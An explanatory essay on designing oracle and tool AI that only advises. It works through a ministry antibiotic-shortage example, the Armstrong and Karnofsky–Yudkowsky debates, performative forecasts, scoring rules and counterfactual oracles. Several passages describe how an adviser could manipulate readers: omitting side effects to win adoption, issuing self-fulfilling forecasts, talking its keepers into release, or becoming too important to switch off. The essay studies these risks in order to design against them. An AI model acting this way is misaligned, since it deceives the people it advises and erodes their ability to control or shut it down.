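# Designing oracle and tool AI that advises without acting

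## What oracles and tools are, and why answering a question can cause harm

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only through its answers to questions. A tool AI computes and explains options but leaves it to a person to carry one out. Both are called "advisers" here, as distinct from agents, which are AI systems that select and carry out actions to bring about outcomes. Advisers interest researchers because they seem to offer most of the benefits of a very capable machine, such as a better grasp of medicine or logistics than any expert has, while people still make the decisions.

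The name "oracle" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. Bostrom also uses "genie" for an agent that tries to carry out its owner's wishes, and "sovereign" for one that acts on its own goals without waiting for commands.

### One request put to each of them

Suppose that a health ministry is running out of an injectable antibiotic and turns to an AI system for help.

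A ministry asks an oracle, "What would end the shortage by March?" The oracle recommends reopening the idle production line at a certain factory and estimates the cost and the chance of success. It does nothing further, and someone at the ministry decides whether to act on the answer.

A tool AI handles the request roughly the way a route planner handles a journey. It scores several options (imports, rationing, the idle line, a subsidy for a second manufacturer) and displays them with their likely consequences. The official can rule out imports or cut the budget and look at the list again.

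An agent orders the raw material, writes to the suppliers and moves the money. If the agent is a genie, it does this because the ministry told it to end the shortage, then waits for another command. A sovereign with a standing goal of keeping the population healthy may not need a request, and could be buying up antibiotics before the ministry notices a shortage.

Oracles and tools differ much less from each other than either does from an agent. An oracle that is asked which plans are best does a tool's job. More importantly, both definitions describe the machine's output but not how it chooses one answer over another, and the way it chooses can cause harm.

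### Scores, expected scores and episodes

An objective function is the quantity that training or selection makes a system score highly on. For the ministry's adviser it might be the number of vials that reach hospitals by March. The writers of 2012 mostly said "utility function", and meant a score over outcomes that a system maximises. They also used "parameter" for any quantity by which a system compares options; vials delivered is a parameter in that sense. (In machine learning the same word usually means the adjustable numbers inside a model, which is a different thing.)

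A plan's outcome is uncertain, so the system has to use an expected score, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability. Suppose the idle line has a 60% chance of yielding 10,000 vials and a 40% chance of yielding none. Its expected score is 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 0 = 6,000. Imports would bring 5,000 for certain, so a system that ranks plans by expected vials puts the idle line first.

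The idle line needs a solvent that the maker of an epilepsy drug also needs, and there isn't enough for both. The resulting shortage of the epilepsy drug is a side effect, a change in the world that an answer causes and that the user did not ask for. The score doesn't reflect this shortage, because the vial count stays at 6,000 whether or not people with epilepsy go without their medicine.

An episode is the period whose results count towards the system's score for one answer. If a reviewer gives the answer a final mark the same afternoon, the episode ends then, and nothing that happens in March can change the score. If the score depends on what happens to the vials, the episode runs until March. If the episode covers several questions, an answer can earn credit by leading the ministry to return with an easier question.

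### From an answer to a harm

The claim that an adviser which "only answers" can still do serious damage rests on several premises, and it helps to have them apart.

1. People act on the answers.
2. The system's score depends on results that those people's actions change.
3. Some answer that steers people where they would not knowingly go has a higher expected score than any plain answer.
4. Training, or the system's own search, is strong enough to find such an answer.
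5. The people who read it do not catch the problem in time.

If all five hold, the adviser causes large unintended effects even though it can only put text on a screen. In that sense an answer is an action with consequences, like a bank transfer, except that the consequences come through the person who reads it.

People act on an oracle's answers, since advice is useful only if it affects what they do. Whether the system gains from those actions depends on how its designer scores it. A system scored by checking its sums against known results gains nothing from what readers do next. The same is often true of a system scored on its forecasts, but some forecasts come true because people read them, so readers' actions can raise the system's score.

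The ministry's adviser can raise its score by steering officials' decisions. Suppose officials adopt the plan half the time if the adviser's description of the idle line mentions the solvent, and nine times in ten if it leaves the solvent out. If the plan yields 6,000 vials when adopted and none otherwise, the expected score is 0.5 × 6,000 = 3,000 with the solvent mentioned and 0.9 × 6,000 = 5,400 without. A system that maximises vials over an episode lasting until March will therefore leave the solvent out. It can do this without malice and without seeing itself as deceiving anyone. Training that reinforces high-scoring behaviour will also reinforce the omission.

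Whether a better-scoring manipulative answer exists depends on the question and on what the score leaves out. There probably isn't one for converting a dose from milligrams to millilitres, but there very likely is for a plan with a hundred steps and a thousand consequences. A more capable system is more likely to find such an answer, so an objective function that is safe in a weak adviser may be dangerous in a strong one, and testing the weak one may not reveal the danger. Whether a reader notices the problem depends on what they know. A ministry pharmacist might well know about the solvent, but she is less likely to know what a novel protein does in the liver.

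An adviser can also cause harm without steering. It may honestly describe the idle line as the plan with the most expected vials, but not mention epilepsy because nobody asked. If the ministry follows that advice, the second shortage happens anyway. Because honest answers can still lead to harm, a designer has to consider side effects separately.

### The oracle's risks

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined oracle AI in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

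Armstrong gave the core of the reasoning in a companion paper he wrote alone, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. His oracle sits in a sealed machine with no manipulators, and people reach it only by text, so it can affect the world only through what it says. A superhumanly persuasive system could exploit each keeper's weaknesses, or offer a world without disease in exchange for its freedom. It could also give people brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. Even without deceiving anyone, it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

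Armstrong's evidence on persuasion came from a set of games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, played a confined AI trying to talk human gatekeepers into letting him out. The gatekeepers stood to win $10 if they kept him in, and he persuaded them to release him in three of five games. This is fair evidence that a clever talker can persuade a gatekeeper who has little at stake, but not that an oracle would try. Armstrong wrote about what the oracle could do "if it wanted to", but gave no reason, based on how such a system works, why it would want to.

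He still recommended oracles over free-acting AI. He argued that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build different values into an autonomous system, but all of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. He reasoned that a specification everyone shares must be far shorter than one that spells out a whole morality, and so easier to get right. The solvent example shows the limit of this argument. These groups may agree that an oracle should answer accurately, but once the designer must decide which side effects count, and how much an epilepsy patient's medicine weighs against an antibiotic, their disagreements about values return on a smaller scale.

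Armstrong divided methods for controlling an oracle into limits on what it can do and attempts to shape its motivation, and he added checks meant to catch it misbehaving. In one simple check that is still sound, people ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time. After the oracle has answered, they choose a random sample of, say, a thousand answers and verify each in full. Armstrong thought the motivation methods had the most room for improvement, but he admitted that solving motivation completely would amount to solving safe AI in general.

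### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that this literature had started from the wrong kind of system. His 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, in a passage that another forum user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, used Google Maps as its model. It scores possible routes, shows the best one, and lets the user change the settings or ignore the result. No single quantity drives everything it does, so nothing would lead it to deceive users.

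Karnofsky described an agent and a tool as two short programs with the same first step, which is to calculate which action A would maximise parameter P, given a fixed data set D. The agent then executes A. The tool instead summarises the calculation for the user, including what A is, its likely intermediate outcomes, and which other actions also score well. Neither of the tool's steps, alone or combined, is an instruction to maximise anything in the world, so Karnofsky considered it a category error to say that such a program wants something. He distinguished tools from oracles for this reason, because the oracles he had read about were either hostile systems in a box or systems carefully designed to want to be helpful.

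Karnofsky answered three objections. The first was that general AI would arise by rewriting its own code and become an agent in the process. He replied that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, and the result would be a new tool. The second was that scoring options well requires collecting data, which is acting. His tool works from existing data and, when more would help, displays a proposal to collect it. The third was that people racing for power would build agents regardless. He thought a programmer reckless enough to do that would also ignore theories of safe agents, so the remedy is security measures.

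All of this depends on whether the first step can be separated from the second. Karnofsky pointed out that the two are separate in most existing software, but said he was "not highly confident" that they must be in a general intelligence, and he offered no argument that they would be.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, examined Karnofsky's sketch of a tool AI, written in an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn. In the sketch, the program turns the user's request into a utility function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest utility. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had explained how four components would work: understanding what the user wants, modelling the world, finding good plans without trying them all, and explaining the result.

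The third is less safe than it looks. No program can run through all possible actions. Even for Rubik's Cube, where anyone can check a solution exactly, several people needed about thirty years of research to produce a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves. A general planner would have to take shortcuts, so its answer would depend on which plans its search can easily generate as well as on what the user asked for. To beat human planners, it might also have to do original research and write new programs, which is very different from looking up a route.

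Yudkowsky's main objection concerned how the tool explains its plans to people. Suppose that the tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. Nobody can verify by hand that the protein folds as the tool predicts, so the user has to take the plan on faith. If the designer requires plans that people can understand, the system must select explanations by their effect on the reader, and the designer must specify which effect is good. If the system is scored on accurate predictions, it can score well by making a self-fulfilling one. In an example that Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, reads that death is certain, and kills himself, which ends the disease with no treatment cost. If the system is scored on good outcomes, it can score well by making a false statement that leads people to one. If it is scored on the reader's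 happiness, it can score well by persuading people to take drugs. Yudkowsky concluded that "Just make suggestions" was "in the end, just more English", which still leaves the designer to define a good suggestion.

One might summarize this as saying that searching for a good plan is dangerous no matter who carries it out. That goes further than Yudkowsky's text, where the danger comes from explanations, plans that people cannot check, and loose specification. He said he was not calling any particular failure certain. He also conceded that he had made little progress in stating precisely what people gain when a human approves a machine's suggestion. This is a fairly large gap, because the whole case for advisers depends on that gain.

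*Tools versus agents* (Armstrong, 2012) considers a superintelligent tool with no objectives except those its users supply. Its best plans will consist of steps like "fund that laboratory, send this email to that politician", without labels like "kill everyone", so users will depend on a summary to learn where the steps lead. Safety then depends on the standard for a good summary, as it depends on the utility function in an agent. People can't choose that standard by comparing sample summaries, because they don't know what the samples summarise.

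Armstrong's second point is that the tool's ranking favours plans that people won't abandon halfway. A plan that began with a string of murders would score badly, and the tool would never list it, because the people carrying it out would stop after one or two. But the ranking also favours harmful plans that nobody will want to stop, or will want to stop only when it is too late, and plans that bring people back to the tool for further advice. Armstrong rated the tool as slightly safer than a free agent, and preferred the oracle.

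### The rejoinder, and what remains open

Karnofsky responded in the comments under Yudkowsky's reply, using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, as a test case. He suggested that the program compute the best policy and print it using a fixed procedure not driven by a utility function. Another fixed procedure would answer questions of the form "What will be its effect on this?" The program would contain no code to implement the policy. People would inspect the result, adjust the program until the policy looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means.

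A commenter under *Tools versus agents* put the same thought more compactly: a tool does not try to produce output that maximises P, it reports which plans have a high P. The difference is easy to write down. Let E[P | …] stand for the expected value of P given whatever follows the bar. Karnofsky's tool does this:

- find the plan *a* with the highest E[P | people carry out *a*], and print it in a fixed format.

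The system that Yudkowsky and Armstrong feared does this:

- find the message *m* with the highest E[P | people read *m*], and print it.

In the ministry's case, the first computation gives the idle line 6,000 vials however anyone describes it, so hiding the solvent gains nothing. The second computation compares the wordings themselves, and 5,400 beats 3,000. The rejoinder therefore succeeds against the strongest form of the charge. A planner's objective need not depend on how people respond to its report, and an argument that assumes it does is assuming its own conclusion.

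It doesn't succeed completely. Another commenter on Armstrong's post observed that the result depends on how the designer defines P. If P reflects how the operators respond to seeing the plan, the score again includes the consequences of producing the plan. If it doesn't, the designer loses the most natural way to define a good plan. The murders in Armstrong's example illustrate a similar problem, because "people carry out *a*" already includes a prediction about what people will put up with.

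On the fixed procedure for explaining, Yudkowsky replied that AIXI's model of the world is a mixture over every possible program, with no part that anyone could read as "vials" or "patients". He added that a question about effects is really a question about the effects the user cares about. In his example, one of two plans for getting his grandmother out of a burning house destroys her music collection. A system that doesn't know that music matters may not list the loss, and it can't list every effect because the list would never end. Karnofsky answered that programmers have repeatedly built usable displays on top of calculations that no human could follow. They also disagreed about the winning program of the Netflix Prize, a blend of 107 algorithms. Neither had checked, but Yudkowsky thought its recommendations were practically impossible to explain, and Karnofsky supposed that its builders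 had good ways of looking inside.

Both sides of the exchange also assumed that somebody writes the program. Today's language models are trained instead, and when people rate a model's answers, they rate the message they read. This is much closer to the second computation than to the first, even if nobody intended it. Karnofsky's separation may still be possible in a trained system, but its builders would have to engineer it and then show that it holds.

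He also said that tools should be the default picture of how general AI will work. One commenter on *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a 2023 forum post, judged that both camps had been fairly wrong, partly because single systems had become useful for far more things than the tool camp expected. Developers have since built many agents. Their choice to build agents doesn't settle whether an adviser would be safe, so it matters less to a designer than it may seem.

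### The choices in order

Preventing people from acting on an adviser's answers would make it useless, so the proposals target the other premises. The design choices come in a rough order because the objective function shapes the system that training produces, and every later restriction has to work on that system.

The designer first decides how to grade an answer. A proper scoring rule marks forecasts so that stating one's true expectation earns the best expected score, and it works as long as the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. When it does, the designer can instead grade only answers that nobody reads, as in a counterfactual oracle, and must then choose how often to hide an answer. The designer next decides how to train the system. One proposal, the Scientist AI of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, is a predictor with no preference among outcomes. These designs all try to keep the score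 from depending on what readers do with the answer.

Another safeguard is to limit the answers an oracle can give. A low-bandwidth oracle must choose from a short list of permitted answers, so it has fewer manipulative ones to find. Keeping episodes short excludes later results from the score. A quantilizer weakens the search for high-scoring answers by picking at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of what a trusted source, such as a human adviser, would produce. It therefore seldom picks the extreme answer with the highest score.

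The task score needs a separate term for side effects. The designer can measure how much an answer changes the world compared with some baseline, call this R, and subtract μR from the score, where μ is the weight of the penalty. If the epilepsy shortage gives the idle line an R of 2,000 and imports have an R of zero, the idle line scores higher than imports only if μ is below 0.5. A large enough μ would rule out every plan that does anything, leaving the ministry with no useful advice.

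Before an answer is released, a final check can withhold it if its estimated probability of causing harm is above a threshold τ. This helps with problems that readers would miss, provided the estimate is reasonably accurate. Once the adviser is in use, its owners have to resist commercial pressure to let it carry out its own advice.

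## Scoring forecasts that change what they forecast

The first design choice is how to grade an answer, and forecasts look like the easiest answers to grade. The oracle states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it. A scoring rule is proper if it favours stating one's true expectation, and strictly proper if every other report earns a worse expected score. For a yes-or-no event, the true expectation is the event's probability.

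Squared error is the easiest rule to check. Let p be the stated probability, and let the outcome be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (p − outcome)². If the event's true chance is c, the expected penalty is

c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c).

The second term reflects how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero when p equals c and positive otherwise, so the honest report is best. If the true chance is 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.3 and 0.25 for stating 0.5. Another strictly proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Its negative is the loss that developers use to train large language models, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring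 rules*.

The proof treats c as fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this assumption stated in a 1956 paper, which requires that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. An oracle whose answers people use usually won't meet that condition.

### Where the proof breaks

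Suppose the ministry asks for the chance that the idle production line will be running by March, and publishes the answer. Without any forecast, the chance is 30%. A hopeful forecast encourages suppliers and staff to commit, and every ten percentage points in the forecast add five to the real chance. After people have read a forecast p, the chance is therefore f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p.

A performative forecast changes the probability of what it forecasts once people read it. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the "performative utterance" in the philosophy of language, a sentence that changes the world by being spoken. Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in 2020.

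With f(p) in place of c, the expected penalty becomes (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)). The forecaster can now change both terms.

| Forecast p | Real chance f(p) | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The only accurate forecast is 0.6, but the best-scoring forecast is 1. Claiming certainty adds 0.04 to the oracle's penalty for inaccuracy but removes 0.08 because the event has become more predictable. The ministry may not mind, since it wants the line to open. But suppose the question had been whether hospitals will run out of the antibiotic, and forecasting a shortage makes them hoard it. With the same numbers, the oracle would forecast a shortage with certainty and raise its probability to 80%, when an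 accurate forecast would have left it at 60%.

### Several answers that come true

A forecast p is self-consistent if it is still correct after people have read it, so that p = f(p). Such a p is called a fixed point of f. At least one exists if f is continuous, and there is exactly one if a change in the forecast always moves the real chance by a smaller amount, as in the ministry's case.

If the reaction to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above one half. Distancing prevents the wave when the forecast is high, and the wave happens when the forecast is low, so every forecast is wrong.

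The opposite problem arises when several different forecasts would each be correct if announced. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will also read the answer, which will affect how much funding she gets and how hard everyone works. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would be correct if announced, but 0.8 is unstable. Near 0.8, the real chance moves by about 1.17 points for each point of forecast, so a forecast slightly below 0.8 produces a chance that is lower still.

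All three numbers would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one the oracle should report. Any rule for choosing among them therefore also influences the founder's future, which she didn't ask the oracle to do. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to manipulate such a rule to get outcomes that suit the system.

Squared error is a poor rule for this purpose. On the exact curve that Heitzig supplies for the founder's prospects, a forecaster graded by squared error does best by announcing either 0 or 1. Each has an expected penalty of 0.05, compared with 0.09 for announcing 0.1 or 0.9. The founder's company has a 5% chance of surviving after an announcement of 0 and a 95% chance after an announcement of 1, but the forecaster's choice between them depends on something other than accuracy because they score equally.

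*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model predicts outcomes given the prediction that people will see, and a separate decision rule selects which prediction to issue. By changing only the decision rule, the experimenters could use the same model to maximise a different outcome.

### How far a scored forecaster strays

The ministry's example may be a special case, so it matters how often forecasters have a reason to misreport and by how much. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a forecaster that knows f and chooses the report with the highest expected score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct a reaction that has only one self-consistent report but gives some other report a higher expected score. They also show that if the reaction is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth ones, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent,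 excluding reports that give some outcome probability exactly 0 or 1.

They then show that, for squared error and a yes-or-no question, the gap between the reported probability and the real one is at most half the slope of f, which is how far the real chance moves per unit of forecast. The ministry's slope is 0.5, so the gap can be at most 0.25, and it is actually 0.2. In their simulations, some forecasters reach the bound at every slope up to 0.5, so a designer can't count on a smaller gap. A designer who will tolerate an error of two percentage points should therefore accept only questions with a slope below 0.04. Doing so requires a rough idea of how readers will react.

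A different scoring rule can shrink the error. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that exponential rules can make it as small as the designer likes. But the stakes then vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might stand to win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and only a few cents near one-half, and a trained model might forecast much worse where the stakes are low. The researchers also prove that every rule that achieves the same accuracy has this defect. With three or more outcomes, such as "before March, later, or never", no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

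A simulation of questions with five outcomes generated 1,000 random linear reactions to the forecast, of which 948 ran to completion. The best-scoring report was on average 0.10 away from the truth, about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. These toy settings are weak evidence of how strongly real readers react, but they suggest that errors of this kind are common.

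Boeken and colleagues propose a score that estimates only a forecast's inaccuracy, leaving out the unpredictability term that causes the trouble with squared error. Suppose the same forecast p applies to two independent cases, such as two similar factories, with outcomes y₁ and y₂. The product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) then has an expected value of (p − f(p))², which is zero for a self-consistent forecast and positive for any other. This works well for a forecast that covers many patients, but not for the ministry's forecast for March, which has only one outcome. The score also rates the founder's 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 as equally perfect, so it doesn't help choose among them.

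### Which kinds of training exploit the influence

A forecaster trained on data may not behave like the one in these proofs. Ordinary training moves a forecast towards the outcomes that followed it, without calculating how the forecast affected them. If the ministry's oracle starts with a forecast of 0.3, the line opens 45% of the time, so training moves the forecast to 0.45, then to 0.525 and 0.5625, and so on towards 0.6. Oesterheld and colleagues show that several procedures of this kind end at or near a self-consistent answer. They consider this potentially safer, because the system is honest and doesn't optimise which answer it reaches.

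Chance or habit may still determine which forecast retraining settles on, because the result depends on the starting point. On Heitzig's curve, retraining that starts at 0.4 goes to 0.31, then 0.23, and eventually to 0.1, while retraining that starts at 0.85 ends at 0.9. Simple retraining is also sure to converge only when the forecast's influence is weak. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that just above that limit, finding a self-consistent model becomes as hard as finding an equilibrium in a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method.

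*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists ways training could still produce a forecaster that exploits its influence. The model might learn to search possible answers for the one with the best expected score. Some process other than gradient descent might select the models whose forecasts turned out well. A model trained only on historical data might also generalise badly once its forecasts can affect outcomes. A commenter on the forum post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* doubted that training on forecasts that have no effects could give a model the right incentives for forecasts that do.

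Some older experiments support the selection route. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests in which a learner could improve its results either by predicting well or by changing the data it would face next. In one, the learner had to predict two random numbers that each averaged zero. If it raised one of its predictions above 0.5, the other number stopped being random at the next step and became easier to predict. Learners trained with plain gradient descent almost never did this. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, learners often did change the data, although the scoring formula was the same.

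A second test showed that leaving out future rewards doesn't reliably make a learner short-sighted. The learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lost it half a point now and gained it a full point in the next round. Its designers set it to count only the current round, which should have made it defect. In three of five runs of Q-learning, a standard algorithm, it still cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it tended to repeat its moves, its records linked cooperation with good scores.

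Krueger and colleagues largely suppressed the behaviour in both tests by rotating learners among copies of the environment, so that the benefit of changing one copy went to another learner. The remedy didn't work well in their simulation of a news recommender. There, population-based training produced more accurate predictions of clicks and also larger shifts in users' interests, though the extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. They had built the simulation so that recommendations change users, so it can't show how much real readers change, but it does show that how developers select a system matters as well as how they score it. A company makes the same kind of selection when it tries several versions of an adviser on live users and keeps the one with the best forecasting record.

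Language models can also influence the data their successors learn from, an effect Wang, Cai and colleagues study in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. If a model serves some group of users badly, those users send fewer queries, and the next model has less of their data to learn from. Krueger and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback, but it can happen without any model exploiting it for a better score.

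### Asking about each possible response

Forecasts affect outcomes mostly through what people decide to do, so the ministry could ask for one forecast that assumes it reopens the line and another that assumes it imports the drug. Boeken and colleagues prove that such conditional forecasts have a correct answer whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the response. In their Covid-19 example, the correct answers are that the wave is certain without social distancing and won't happen with it. Both remain correct after the government reads them.

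Only one of the conditional forecasts can be checked against an outcome, and the forecaster can influence which one. Hudson explains this with an example by Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to the ministry. Suppose that reopening the line has a 50% chance of ending the shortage and imports have a 25% chance. If the oracle reports both honestly, the ministry reopens the line, and the oracle's expected logarithmic score is −0.69. If it claims that the line has only a 20% chance, the ministry chooses imports, the worse option, and the false forecast is never tested. The oracle's forecast for imports is accurate, and their result is easier to predict, so the oracle's expected score rises to −0.56.

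Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when there is a single forecaster and the ministry always takes the option it likes best. A designer could instead reward the forecaster for good outcomes, but would then have to specify which outcomes are good.

Hudson's remedy is to make two or more forecasters compete. Each receives its own score minus the others' average, so with two forecasters the final scores always add up to zero. The ministry believes the most favourable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best.

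Suppose forecaster A claims 20% for the line while B honestly says 50%. The ministry believes B and reopens the line. A's raw score averages −0.92 and B's −0.69, so A's net score is −0.22 and B's is +0.22. If A exaggerates instead by claiming a 90% chance for imports, the ministry chooses imports and A's net score averages −1.19. If both understate the line in the same way, each gets zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth. A forecaster gains nothing by steering the ministry towards a more predictable option, because that raises the other's raw score by the same amount.

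Hudson proves that in equilibrium, the ministry takes the option it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities, and every forecast for that option is honest. Hudson also proves that among rules that treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so a designer is unlikely to find the right incentives by accident.

The proofs assume that all the forecasters know the same true probabilities, but real systems will have different information or make the same mistake. The proofs also assume that the options are detailed enough. If "import" covers several suppliers, a forecast can still affect which supplier the ministry picks. Forecasters have only a weak incentive to be honest about options that the ministry doesn't take. The ministry can strengthen this incentive by occasionally choosing at random, and Hudson shows that the random choice can exclude options the ministry would never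 risk.

Hudson tested the idea in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately made training account for each forecast's effect on the decision. Models trained without competition became better at forecasting whichever action the decision-maker took but worse at forecasting actions in general, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. When models competed in zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy rose. This training also removed manipulation from models that had already learned it. One version produced two different forecasts from the same model by randomly disabling parts of it, which gives some evidence that the method still works when forecasters disagree, but not much about forecasters with different sources of information.

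### Answering with a set

Heitzig leaves the oracle's influence alone and tries to take away its choice. People consult an oracle in order to be moved by the answer, he argues, and for that reason he also objects to asking what would happen if nobody read it. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, which it finds by a fixed procedure:

1. Estimate the event's chance if the oracle gives no answer. This baseline is the first member of the set.
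2. For every smaller set that a reader could pick out of the current one, estimate the event's chance if the oracle announced that smaller set.
3. Add all these chances to the set, and repeat until it stops growing.

The procedure can take infinitely many rounds, in which case the oracle must also include the limits that the numbers approach. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a smallest set of this kind exists, because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions it produces. However a reader narrows the answer down, the resulting chance is still in the set. If the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

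The answer is simplest if the oracle may report only intervals. Heitzig proves that the interval then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent answer that repeated forecasting from the baseline would approach. The proof assumes that the reaction to a single number is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and that the reaction to an interval always lies within the range of reactions to the numbers in it.

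The ministry's reaction, 0.3 + 0.5p, meets the first requirement. The formula doesn't cover how people respond to ranges, so we have to assume the second, which holds if, for example, they respond to the midpoint. Starting from the baseline of 0.3, the forecasts rise to 0.45, then 0.525, and so on towards 0.6, and the oracle reports "0.3 to 0.6". If readers respond to the midpoint, 0.45, the chance becomes 0.525, which is inside the interval.

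This gives the ministry a less precise forecast. Only one answer, 0.6, was self-consistent, so there was no choice between answers to remove, yet the interval is 30 points wide. The width depends on the slope. With a slope of 0.1, the interval would be 0.3 to 0.33, which is precise enough for most decisions.

Heitzig assumes a baseline of 0.4 for the founder and supposes that ambiguity unsettles her, which breaks the second requirement. Without the restriction to intervals, the procedure returns everything from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus some isolated points, and leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. A variant that must include every self-consistent number returns 0.10 to 0.90, which is even-handed but of little help to someone deciding whether to quit her job. A designer has to choose between the two versions in advance. A baseline above 0.8 would lead towards the optimistic answer, so whoever estimates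 the baseline has some of the power that Heitzig wanted to remove.

He proposes that one network estimate the reactions and a separate search compute the set, with no training signal passing from the set back to the network. This removes the direct training incentive to skew the estimates. But Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that selecting among whole systems by their forecasting record could restore that incentive.

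The procedure also needs an estimate of how people would react to every candidate answer, although only the answer they receive can be compared with an outcome. Heitzig lists this as an open problem. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a general trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

Current language models are mediocre at the related task of predicting how a conversation will change someone's beliefs. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models, some of which steered users towards hidden aims. The best models' predictions correlated with the actual shifts at only about 0.3 to 0.5, and some models consistently predicted too much change or too little. A correlation of 0.5 means the predictions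 account for only a quarter of the variation. People's reactions to a model also change with experience. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) cites laboratory evidence that people alter their prompts as they learn how a model behaves, and rely on it less after seeing it make mistakes. A slope the ministry measured when its oracle was new could be badly out of date a year later.

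## Scoring answers as if nobody will read them

A limit on the slope and Heitzig's sets both depend on an estimate of how readers will react. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a design that needs no such estimate. Its counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody reads its answer, so the oracle's best answer is a forecast of what would happen if the answer stayed hidden.

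A pessimistic starting assumption is that the oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one message it could write would persuade people to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. Switching the oracle off without reward before anyone reads each answer would remove its incentive to write that message, but also its incentive to forecast accurately.

### One question from start to finish

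Suppose that the ministry asks for the chance that the idle production line will be running by March.

1. The ministry defines a quantity F and names the source from which a machine will read it. Here F is 1 if an official register lists the line as running on 1 March, and 0 otherwise.
2. The oracle writes its answer, *o*, where nobody can see it.
3. A random draw decides what happens to the answer. With a small probability ε, it produces an erasure event.
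4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do officials read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic grader waits until March, looks up F and pays the oracle S(F, *o*), where S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − *o*)².

The oracle's expected reward is

ε × E[S(F, *o*) | erasure] + (1 − ε) × 0.

Nobody reads *o* in an erasure, so *o* can't affect F, and E[F | erasure, *o*] equals E[F | erasure] for every answer. Performative forecasts break this condition, but it holds here, so the best answer is *o* = E[F | erasure]. The probability ε multiplies the whole expected reward, so it doesn't change which answer is best.

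An oracle graded on published forecasts did best by claiming certainty that the line would open. The counterfactual oracle gains nothing from that claim, because the chance stays at 30% when its answer is erased. Claiming certainty then has an expected penalty of 0.7, compared with 0.21 for the honest answer of 0.3. The escape message fails for the same reason, since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads the message. By the time people read it, the oracle has already shut down with a reward of zero.

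One draw can cover a batch of questions, with the scores added together. The ministry can also start a new copy of the oracle as soon as the last one has shut down.

### Cutting the arrows in a causal diagram

A causal influence diagram shows this reasoning as a picture. Each variable is a node, with a square for the system's decision and a diamond for its reward, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. The system may benefit from changing a variable if a chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward, but it can change the variable only if a chain also leads from its decision to that variable. In an ordinary question-answering system, arrows lead from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has both the incentive and the ability to influence the world through its answers.

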